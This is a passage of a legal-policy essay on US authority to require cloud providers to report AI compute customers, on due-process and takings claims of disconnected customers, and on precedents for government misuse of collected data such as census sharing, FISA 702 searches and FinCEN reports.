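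The closest precedent for compute reporting is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from all US trading partners. The Court held by six votes to three that the Act authorizes no tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, also in the majority, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

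This reasoning leaves room for checks on foreign customers. IEEPA expressly lets the President "investigate", "regulate" and "compel", and a separate clause covers records and reports, so the government would not have to infer the duty from a vague word. The Court also described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreigners or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and renting chips to a French company is foreign commerce. A challenger who relied on major questions alone would start with only three justices, since Kagan's group found the doctrine unnecessary and the three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers, is a more serious obstacle to requiring reports.

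The government's position would be much weaker if it used either IEEPA or the survey power to decide who may train a model. A license requirement for American developers would affect one of the country's largest industries, and neither statute mentions such a requirement. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

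The remote-access rule has the strongest legal basis of the measures so far, because Commerce has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. The part most open to challenge is the license requirement for data centers abroad that later take on Chinese customers, since no chip has to move. According to Morrison Foerster, that requirement applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. But the export regulations define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country, which gives Commerce a good textual argument.

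A challenger could also cite the Remote Access Security Act, since the House would have had less reason to pass a bill letting Commerce regulate remote access if Commerce already could. But the bill and the November rule don't fully overlap, because the rule requires a license for moving or repurposing chips, while the bill would cover using them over a network.

The bar on ordinary court review matters more in practice than these arguments. A court normally sets aside an agency's action if the agency misread the law or failed to explain itself. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a company must instead show that the agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its power. The Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). *Loper Bright* may not help much either, because it interpreted the general review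 statute, which the export law excludes.

### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

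Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately, without public notice or comment, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to all foreign nationals and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

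The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

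It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A release has usually meant handing over something like source code, but a Fable user never sees the model's code or weights. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the government's likely reply that a user can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on its answers. The essay finds this weak because the same rules exclude compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, since some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology.

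No court settled the matter while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23 and called the harm "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Three days later Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

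Commerce could send a similar letter to a compute provider about one customer. It would still have to identify an export, and it has advised since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network isn't an export. But a provider that received the letter would probably disconnect the customer before disputing it.

### Whether this is licensing

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026), an October Lawfare article, treats the government's handling of new models as licensing in practice. Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light"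 for a general release. In early August officials reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new models, but they did not publish it. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks they do together, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

The government says participation is voluntary. The June 2 executive order that called for the framework says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials can add that the controls on Anthropic responded to a specific security flaw and lasted under three weeks.

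Conner's description fits the companies' behavior better than the government's description does. OpenAI's chief executive called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to get to general availability, which suggests that it needed approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group with quite different politics, also describes a preapproval regime. The evidence is still one order and one request, and it is hard to tell how far the practice extends because the framework is secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain the document (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

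Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge. Even when there is a formal order, judges may differ on how much to defer to security claims. A divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), while a California judge found that the Pentagon's action was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

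### What a disconnected customer can demand

Suppose an official with valid authority orders the provider to disconnect the start-up on day 60 of its 90-day rental. By then the start-up has used 14.4 million chip-hours, which would have cost $28.8 million at an illustrative $2 each. The start-up's weights and its rights under the rental contract are property, so the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies.

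A customer's due process claim depends heavily on whom the order targets. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials cut off a nursing home's public health funding, and residents who would have to move demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Legion would have faced the same difficulty, since Commerce addressed its letter to Anthropic. The start-up would have a much stronger claim if the order named it.

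Courts use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the government owes a person. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. If the order rested on a classifier's alarm, the risk of a mistake could be very high. In the earlier invented example, 21 of every 22 alarms were false. Calling the customer before disconnection would catch many such errors at almost no cost.

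National security does not remove the right to notice. *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned American company give up wind farms near a Navy training area. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to reveal classified material, and it did not review the President's judgment about the threat. A French start-up with model weights on a server in Virginia might be able to rely on the same principle, because the D.C. Circuit has extended due process to a foreign organization with an office in Washington and an interest in a bank account.

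In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterward, but that hearing could come too late for a customer with a short rental. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the government up to 90 days to hear and decide the case of a bank officer it had suspended after his indictment. A start-up with a rental of 90 days or less would have no time left on it after a wait that long.

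It therefore matters whether the provider pauses a training job or deletes it. Training programs regularly save a copy of the weights so that they can resume after a fault. If the provider paused the job and kept the latest copy, the start-up would lose time and money but could continue if it won. If the provider deleted everything, no later hearing could restore the model. An official who wanted deletion would need to justify it separately and would struggle to argue that it couldn't wait.

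The start-up may not be able to recover its losses from the provider, because IEEPA and the Defense Production Act both protect companies from liability for complying in good faith with orders under them. The start-up might instead seek compensation from the government for taking its contract, but *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) makes that difficult. In that case, the government had requisitioned a steel company's output, which left a customer without steel it had contracted to buy at a good price. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the customer's contract but had not taken it, and so owed nothing.

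### When disclosure of a trade secret is a taking

The start-up has a better claim to compensation if the government publishes its secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to sell them. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that disclosing them destroys their value because the owner can no longer keep others from using them. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what protection the law provided when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

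From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data would be a taking. The statute had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose health and safety test data. Monsanto had no takings claim for data from those two periods because it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

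The confidentiality clauses in the three statutes therefore affect property rights as well as privacy. If a developer answered a Defense Production Act survey, asked for confidential treatment, and later found its chip counts and training dates on a public website, it could cite an express promise of confidentiality. Under IEEPA it would have to rely on the general federal ban on officials' disclosure of trade secrets, which the Court in *Monsanto* did not consider a sufficient assurance. Commerce could strengthen developers' protection by adding a confidentiality clause to its own regulation.

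A government might try to avoid paying by announcing in advance that it will publish whatever it receives. The Court accepted this for pesticides after 1978 because the company had chosen to trade its data for permission to sell a dangerous product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable government benefit. Training an ordinary model seems closer to selling raisins, although a government could argue that a model able to design pathogens is closer to a pesticide. The argument that a start-up traded its data for a benefit is weaker still when the provider makes the report, because the start-up has neither submitted anything nor received anything.

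The start-up would first have to prove that it had a trade secret. An invoice total may not qualify, but a detailed traffic log that revealed the model's size might. Giving such a log to an agency that keeps it confidential would not normally be a taking, because competitors still couldn't use it. Even if it were a taking, under *Monsanto* the start-up would ordinarily have to sue for compensation afterward and couldn't stop the disclosure on this ground.

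### State right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to protect access to computing directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first such law. Under the Act, government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be limited to what is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny courts apply to restrictions on speech. The Act lists some qualifying interests, including preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centers. It also requires a risk management policy when an AI system controls critical infrastructure.

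The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has published a similar model bill. Lawmakers in Ohio have introduced a version, and some in New Hampshire have proposed adding the right to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be harder to undo than Montana's, which a later legislature can amend or repeal by an ordinary vote.

If Montana ordered the provider to disconnect the start-up, the state would have to meet this standard. It is less certain whether the standard applies to a duty to report chip-hours, since the customer can keep using the chips. The state could argue that reporting restricts nothing, while the provider could reply that an identity check turns away anyone who fails or refuses it.

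The Montana Act covers only state and local government, and it couldn't bind federal agencies because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states can't obstruct the federal government's lawful operations. It held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that a state may refuse to have its officials carry out a federal program, but that doesn't excuse a private company from obeying federal law. A provider with a data center in Billings, Montana, would need an export license on the same terms as a provider with one in Virginia.

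## How governments could misuse provider data

A provider's report on a customer can cause harm even if the government received it lawfully. Officials might reuse the report for another purpose, search it without suspecting anyone in particular, or use it against critics and business rivals. A badly written reporting requirement could fill the government's files with reports nobody needs, and hackers or employees could leak anything in those files.

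The precedents for misuse involve other kinds of data, such as census forms, tax returns, emails and bank records. There is no publicly documented case of officials misusing a compute report, but officials have received few such reports. Developers and cluster owners reported to the Commerce Department for only about a year before President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026. The precedents can show how misuse happens, but not how often it would happen with compute data.

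### Reuse for another purpose

Lawmakers can later withdraw an agency's promise to keep records confidential, or officials can stretch its exceptions. For example, the law barred the U.S. Census Bureau from revealing facts about identifiable people until March 1942, when the Second War Powers Act suspended that protection for the conduct of the war. Research by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that the bureau had helped lobby for the change (Los Angeles Times, 2007).

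In August 1943, the Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt and asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. One man's reported remark about killing Roosevelt had come up in Congress, but he was already in a mental hospital. The bureau supplied names and addresses, and government records confirmed this only after decades of denials, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that the list had 76 people. The bureau had also helped the War Department intern Japanese Americans on the West Coast by telling it which neighborhoods many of them lived in.

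Seltzer and Anderson say the bureau broke no law, because the 1942 act allowed these disclosures. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, notes that the bureau also gave war-planning agencies information about businesses. This business information is closer to what a compute provider would report, though the harm people remember came from the data on individuals.

A recent case shows how officials can stretch an exception. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal immigration cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289. Tax law allows such disclosures only if the request already includes the taxpayer's name and address, and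 only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation or proceeding. The government told a court that one ICE employee had received all the results.

For 42,695 of the addresses, the IRS matched names and taxpayer numbers without checking the address in ICE's request. Its procedure accepted "any random five or nine digits" in the address field, according to a court opinion quoted by Law & Crime. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address".

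Judges have viewed the written agreement more favorably than the data sharing itself. In February 2026, Judge Edwards (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the tax code probably allows the sharing the agreement describes. Two days later, trial judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld her order blocking further disclosures that did not strictly comply with the law. The court said the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

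ICE already had the addresses by then. According to Thomson Reuters, a Massachusetts judge had barred the agency from using them in February, finding that it was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations separate from civil enforcement. The government appealed to the First Circuit, which scheduled arguments for October 7.

Officials could reuse identity data on cloud customers in similar ways. Immigration officers could use login times and IP addresses to look for a foreign engineer with an expired visa, even if the provider recorded them only to help trace hackers. Data about companies could also help a trade negotiator who wants to know how much computing a French developer rents in Virginia, or a tax inspector comparing a start-up's declared expenses with its chip-hours. Officials might be able to share this data legally, since both the export statute and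 the Defense Production Act let the government lift confidentiality in the national interest.

### Searches without suspicion

Once records are in a searchable database, looking someone up takes little effort, so officials may do it without a good reason. The best documented American example involves Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the database too, and the FBI can search for those Americans by name without a warrant. The FBI's rules require a reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

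The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), unsealed in May 2023, showed that agents had often ignored those rules. McBrien (2023) reports that the FBI had misused the database 278,000 times. Agents had looked up crime victims, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd. In one batch, they searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) quotes the court describing a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries".

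The FBI has since tightened its procedures. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* counts these searches for Americans:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the FBI now follows the search rules 98.5 percent of the time. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the board also worried that the reforms might discourage agents from making proper searches.

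Critics dispute the search counts. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that FBI agents had been using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let them choose whose messages to read. Just Security argues that these were plainly searches, although the FBI neither tracked nor counted them. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the filter more favorably, as a menu for narrowing a search. The surveillance court seems to have shared some of the concern. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the judge who renewed the program in March 2026 objected to tools agencies had built for processing the messages. Recorded searches have fallen, but nobody outside the government can say how many searches went unrecorded.

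Section 702 also affects compute providers directly. In April 2024 Congress required more companies to assist the government, adding service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. *The New York Times* reported that the change came after the government lost a secret court case against a data center company. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for that type of company, but Congress did not put the promise in the statute.

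Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under existing court orders can continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies must still obey orders they received before the lapse (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). One Senate bill would restore the law with a warrant requirement and a narrower definition of who must assist. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

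While those orders last, the government could use Section 702 to read a French start-up's email on American servers if it expected to learn foreign intelligence. It is less clear that training data or model weights count as communications. The risk of suspicionless searches of compute reports depends on what the reports contain. An official browsing a list of the 100 largest customers would learn little that trade journalists don't already suspect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers keep logs of every customer's access and that regulators inspect them. Officials would be much more tempted to browse those logs.

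### Reverse searches of AI users

In a reverse search, investigators start with some activity and ask a company who was responsible, rather than starting with a suspect and looking for evidence as they would in an ordinary search. In *Chatrie*, for example, the police asked Google whose phones had been near a credit union.

Investigators have begun to use chatbot prompts to identify users. In a 2025 child-abuse case, a suspect in an anonymous chat told an undercover officer about his ChatGPT prompts. The government then obtained a warrant asking OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this request appropriately scoped but warns that, without safeguards, officials could misuse the technique.

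The danger depends largely on the prompt. A request for whoever typed a long, unusual prompt will probably identify one person. A request for everyone who asked a chatbot how to get to a particular protest could expose thousands of people, nearly all innocent, and whatever else they discussed in the same conversations. Abdalla reports that people sometimes tell chatbots more than they would type into a search engine. Companies can limit the risk by keeping prompts for less time or not linking them to accounts, because the government can't obtain what a company no longer has. But deleting prompts early makes it harder for the company to investigate misuse.

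If the start-up ran a chatbot on rented chips, investigators would send such a warrant to the start-up, which has the users' accounts. They would more likely ask a compute provider about chip use. Suppose someone anonymously releases a model, and experts estimate that training it took 10^25 FLOP. At the rate in the running example, that is about 7 million H100-hours. An agency could ask every large provider which customers had used that many hours in the past year.

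The request would return the names of every customer with a job that size, though there would be few. The government could legitimately make this request to trace a model that someone had used to attack hospitals, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records. But it could make the same request to identify a developer whose model had merely embarrassed it. The records would be the same in both cases, so whoever reviews the request has to prevent the misuse.

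### Targeting critics and rivals

Officials can also choose an opponent first and then look for a legal power to obtain the opponent's records. Administrative subpoenas make this easy because an agency can issue them without asking a judge.

In March 2017 Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, ordered Twitter to identify the person behind an account that criticized the Trump administration's immigration policy. The order cited a customs law meant for records about imported goods. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day. The department's inspector general later found that the agency might have exceeded its authority.

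In 2025 the department used the same customs law to ask Meta who ran accounts that tracked immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. It withdrew that demand too, in January 2026, after the ACLU challenged it. The following month *The New York Times* reported that the department had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about accounts that criticized ICE or reported its agents' locations, and that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them. The department said it had broad subpoena power and needed to keep its officers safe. Some of the accounts may have posed a danger to officers. But by dropping its demands when users challenged them, the department kept judges from deciding whether the demands were lawful, and users who could not find a lawyer in time lost their anonymity.

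A critic who rents computing power would be similarly exposed. Federal law already lets an agency subpoena a cloud customer's name, payment details and login IP addresses without a judge's approval. A know-your-customer rule would make those details more reliable by requiring the provider to check them. It could also require the provider to keep them for years after the account closes.

Companies can be targets too. In early 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of its AI model Claude, Anthropic refused to allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, under powers designed to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. The government replied that it was reacting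 to the company's conduct in a contract dispute, and that the military could not rely on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. The California judge found unlawful retaliation, while the divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion. The two courts reviewed orders made under different procurement laws, so both rulings could stand.

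The dispute shows that a leading AI developer can be in open conflict with a government that receives reports on its work, although neither side's case depended on compute data. Officials would learn from those reports when the company was most vulnerable. If the start-up in the running example had angered a powerful official, that official could see from a monthly report that the start-up was two-thirds through a 90-day training run, when an inspection or suspension would be especially expensive. The official could give a plausible safety reason, and the start-up would struggle to prove that there was another motive.

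Business rivals could also benefit from provider data. In 2025 Elon Musk owned the AI company xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff gained access to databases at several federal agencies. There is no public evidence that xAI received competitors' secrets this way, but someone in Musk's position could learn a good deal about a competitor's plans from compute reports.

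### Over-reporting

Banks must report large cash transactions to FinCEN, along with any transactions they find suspicious. They risk a large fine if they miss a suspicious transaction but face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, and the law protects them if the customer sues. The law also forbids them to tell the customer about the report. Banks have responded by filing many reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023, in addition to 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

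It is hard to say how many of these reports are useful. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the suspicious-activity reports that banks filed. The group wants fewer duties for its members, and its measure excludes cases in which investigators read a report without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because a database can help many investigators even if most of its entries describe people who did nothing wrong.

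The entries on innocent customers stay in the database, where officials can search them. The House Judiciary Committee reported in December 2024 that some 14,000 government employees had searched FinCEN's data more than three million times in the previous year, without warrants. It also said that after the January 6 attack, federal officials had given banks material suggesting they search customers' payments for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". The committee had a Republican majority and was investigating a Democratic administration, so its account of officials' motives deserves some caution. The number of searches is easier to accept, since FinCEN built the database for investigators to use.

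A compute rule could create the same incentives. The capability test in the January 2024 draft was so vague that a cautious provider would have reported every foreign customer training a language model. A provider that used an automated classifier and feared fines would probably forward every job the classifier flagged, and customers flagged by mistake might never find out.

Over-reporting also makes monitoring less effective. In the earlier invented example, officials with about 2,100 reports to read would have less time for each of the 95 that mattered. A numerical threshold avoids most of the problem, because a provider has no reason to report a customer well below it. Commerce could also reduce defensive reporting by penalizing only willful failures to report, or by telling providers which of their reports were useful.

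### Leaks and insiders

Records can also leak even if no official decides to misuse them. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested security at 25 "neoclouds", the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes what the testers found on 32 clusters between April and July.

One provider gave the testers a dashboard for monitoring their own four machines. When it also showed another customer's machine, they investigated and found that the dashboard got its data with an access key that worked for every customer. Only the display kept customers' readings separate. The testers could use the key directly to obtain the logs and measurements of banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

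Much of what they could see was usage data, the kind a compute-reporting rule would rely on. If the start-up had been a customer, the key would have revealed a good deal about its business:

| Exposed data | What it could reveal about the start-up |
|---|---|
| Live chip utilization | Whether training is running, stalled or finished, and a better estimate of its total FLOP |
| Traffic between chips | Clues to the model's size and design |
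| Project names | What its teams are working on |
| Request counts for running models | How many people use its chatbot |
| Customers of resellers | That it is the real user of an account in another company's name |

Other flaws exposed content. At a different provider, old software and poor separation between customers let the testers run commands on another customer's machines, which they showed using a second account of their own. One of the provider's customers was a company that answers the public's requests to AI models, and Nanos and colleagues concluded that other customers could have read those requests with little effort.

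The providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the repairs. Nanos and colleagues did not report any theft of data through these flaws. Their sample consisted mostly of smaller companies, so it doesn't represent the whole industry, and SemiAnalysis promotes its own ratings of such providers. But most of the proposed rules would require smaller clouds to keep records, and a duty to store detailed logs for years would give an intruder much more to steal.

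Sending the data to the government would give hackers a second place to steal it from. In 2023 hackers linked to China forged credentials for Microsoft's email service and read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Her department would have received the training reports proposed in the 2024 draft. A foreign intelligence service would have reason to want a list of America's largest training runs, with their dates, locations and security measures.

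A single employee with authorized access can also leak confidential data. A senior adviser at FinCEN copied suspicious-activity reports and gave them to a journalist at BuzzFeed News, and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021. BuzzFeed and its partners used more than 2,100 reports to show how large banks had moved money for suspected criminals. Many readers thought the public benefited from the disclosure, but the customers named in the reports lost their confidentiality whether or not they had done anything wrong.

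### How much a few corporate customers would reveal

Supporters of compute reporting can fairly object that most of these precedents involve far more people and far more intimate facts. The IRS processed a request about 1.28 million individuals, whereas Commerce expected at most about 15 companies to cross its September 2024 thresholds at first. Bank and phone records may show that someone paid a psychiatrist and whom she called, while an invoice for 21.6 million chip-hours shows only that a company trained something large. Companies of this size also have lawyers who can challenge the government in court, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon within weeks.

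This is a strong answer to the fear of mass surveillance, because even a careless official could not learn much about ordinary citizens from 15 companies' chip counts. This also reduces the risk of over-reporting, as long as the duty to report depends on a high threshold and not on a provider's suspicions.

It protects less against targeting and leaks. An official who wants to hurt one AI company needs only that company's entry, and a short list of the most important training runs is more valuable to a spy than a long list of trivial ones. The harm would be commercial and political rather than personal, but it could affect which companies build advanced AI and whether they feel free to criticize the government.

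The number of customers covered by reporting could also grow. Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, and has never raised it. The Supreme Court upheld the reports as covering "abnormally large" transactions, but a family selling a used car for cash can now trigger one. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more customers as chips became cheaper. Some measures, such as the remote-access rule and the 2021 order on foreign customers, already apply to customers who use far less compute than frontier developers. The order would cover individual students and researchers, whose records reveal much more about a person than a large company's do.

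## Legal limits on collection and use

A compute-reporting statute could limit what the government collects, what officials may do with it, and how long they may keep it. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lisa Lu recommends narrowing the information officials may demand and the companies the rules cover, but she warns that giving regulators less information may make the scheme less useful. The effect depends on the safeguard, and some safeguards would leave the scheme almost as useful to regulators.

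### Collecting less

A high computing threshold protects customers below it from all five kinds of misuse: reuse for another purpose, searches without suspicion, targeting of critics and rivals, over-reporting, and leaks. Excluding small-scale computing is the first guardrail that Sastry and colleagues propose.

However, the regulator would miss small but dangerous models and customers who split their work among providers. Suppose the start-up rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers instead of 10,000 from one. Each provider would count fewer than 8 × 10^24 operations, so none would report a job that passed 10^25 in total. To catch this, the government would need a lower threshold or an office that compared all the providers' records, and either would require collecting more data.

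Thresholds also need updating. American companies must report large mergers before completing them, and since 2005 the government has adjusted the main reporting threshold each year for economic growth. It rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025, while the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has never changed. A compute threshold is harder to adjust because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of what a government controls, which would at least require officials to justify the threshold.

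A statute could contain a closed list of what providers must report, such as the customer's name, the chips, the hours and the estimated FLOP. Providers would then have no reason to report vague suspicions. But a closed list doesn't prevent over-reporting if the threshold for reporting is too low. Banks, for example, file more than 20 million reports of cash transactions a year under a purely numerical rule.

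Lawmakers could require reports only on customers who buy large amounts of compute directly, which would keep the start-up's engineers and chatbot users out of the government's files. But if a company bought compute through a reseller, the regulator might see only the reseller's name. Lawmakers could address this by requiring resellers to identify their customers, as the January 2024 draft would have required of foreign resellers.

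### Leaving the records with the provider

Providers could keep their reports until an official makes a specific request, instead of sending them to the government. Gun dealers in the United States have long worked this way. A dealer keeps a form on each buyer, and federal law forbids a central registry of gun owners. When police recover a gun, federal officials trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer. The dealer then looks up the buyer, so the government usually learns one name at a time.

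This system is weakest when a dealer closes, because its forms then go to the federal firearms bureau. The bureau told members of Congress that it held about 920 million such records in late 2021. It says it can't search them by buyer's name, but critics fear that the collection is effectively a gun registry. Some smaller AI cloud providers will probably go out of business too, so a compute statute should specify who takes over their records and when that custodian must delete them.

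Congress tried a similar arrangement for phone records after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting them in bulk. From 2015 the phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court order to get those connected to a particular target. It still received 534 million records in 2017 from orders on 40 targets, because an order could also cover the calls of everyone the target had contacted. In 2018 the agency deleted its entire collection after finding that companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It later stopped using the program, and Congress let the authority lapse in 2020. A compute statute could prevent such broad collection by allowing requests only for a named customer or a precisely described job.

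This safeguard reduces suspicionless searches and reuse of data, and gives hackers one fewer place to steal from. But the regulator would get no early warning about unknown developers.

### European limits on keeping data

American constitutional law does little to limit how long the government can make a company keep records, as long as officials can't see them freely. The European Union's Court of Justice treats a duty to keep data as an intrusion in itself. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive covered nearly everyone in Europe, whether or not they had any link to crime. It also did not adequately limit officials' access to the records, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve that access first.

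*Tele2 Sverige* (2016) applied the same reasoning to national laws. To fight serious crime, governments could order companies to keep data on particular groups or places, but not on the whole population. Except in emergencies, a court or independent body had to approve access in advance, and officials had to notify the people affected once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court set different rules for different kinds of data. The last column below is an analogy to rented computing, which the case did not involve.

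| Data that companies must keep | When a government may require it | Closest compute record |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review | Detailed logs on every customer |
| Traffic and location data for selected people or places | To fight serious crime, for a limited time | Detailed logs on selected or very large customers |
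| IP addresses of everyone's connections | To fight serious crime, for a limited time | Login addresses |
| Names and other identity details | To fight any crime | Know-your-customer records |

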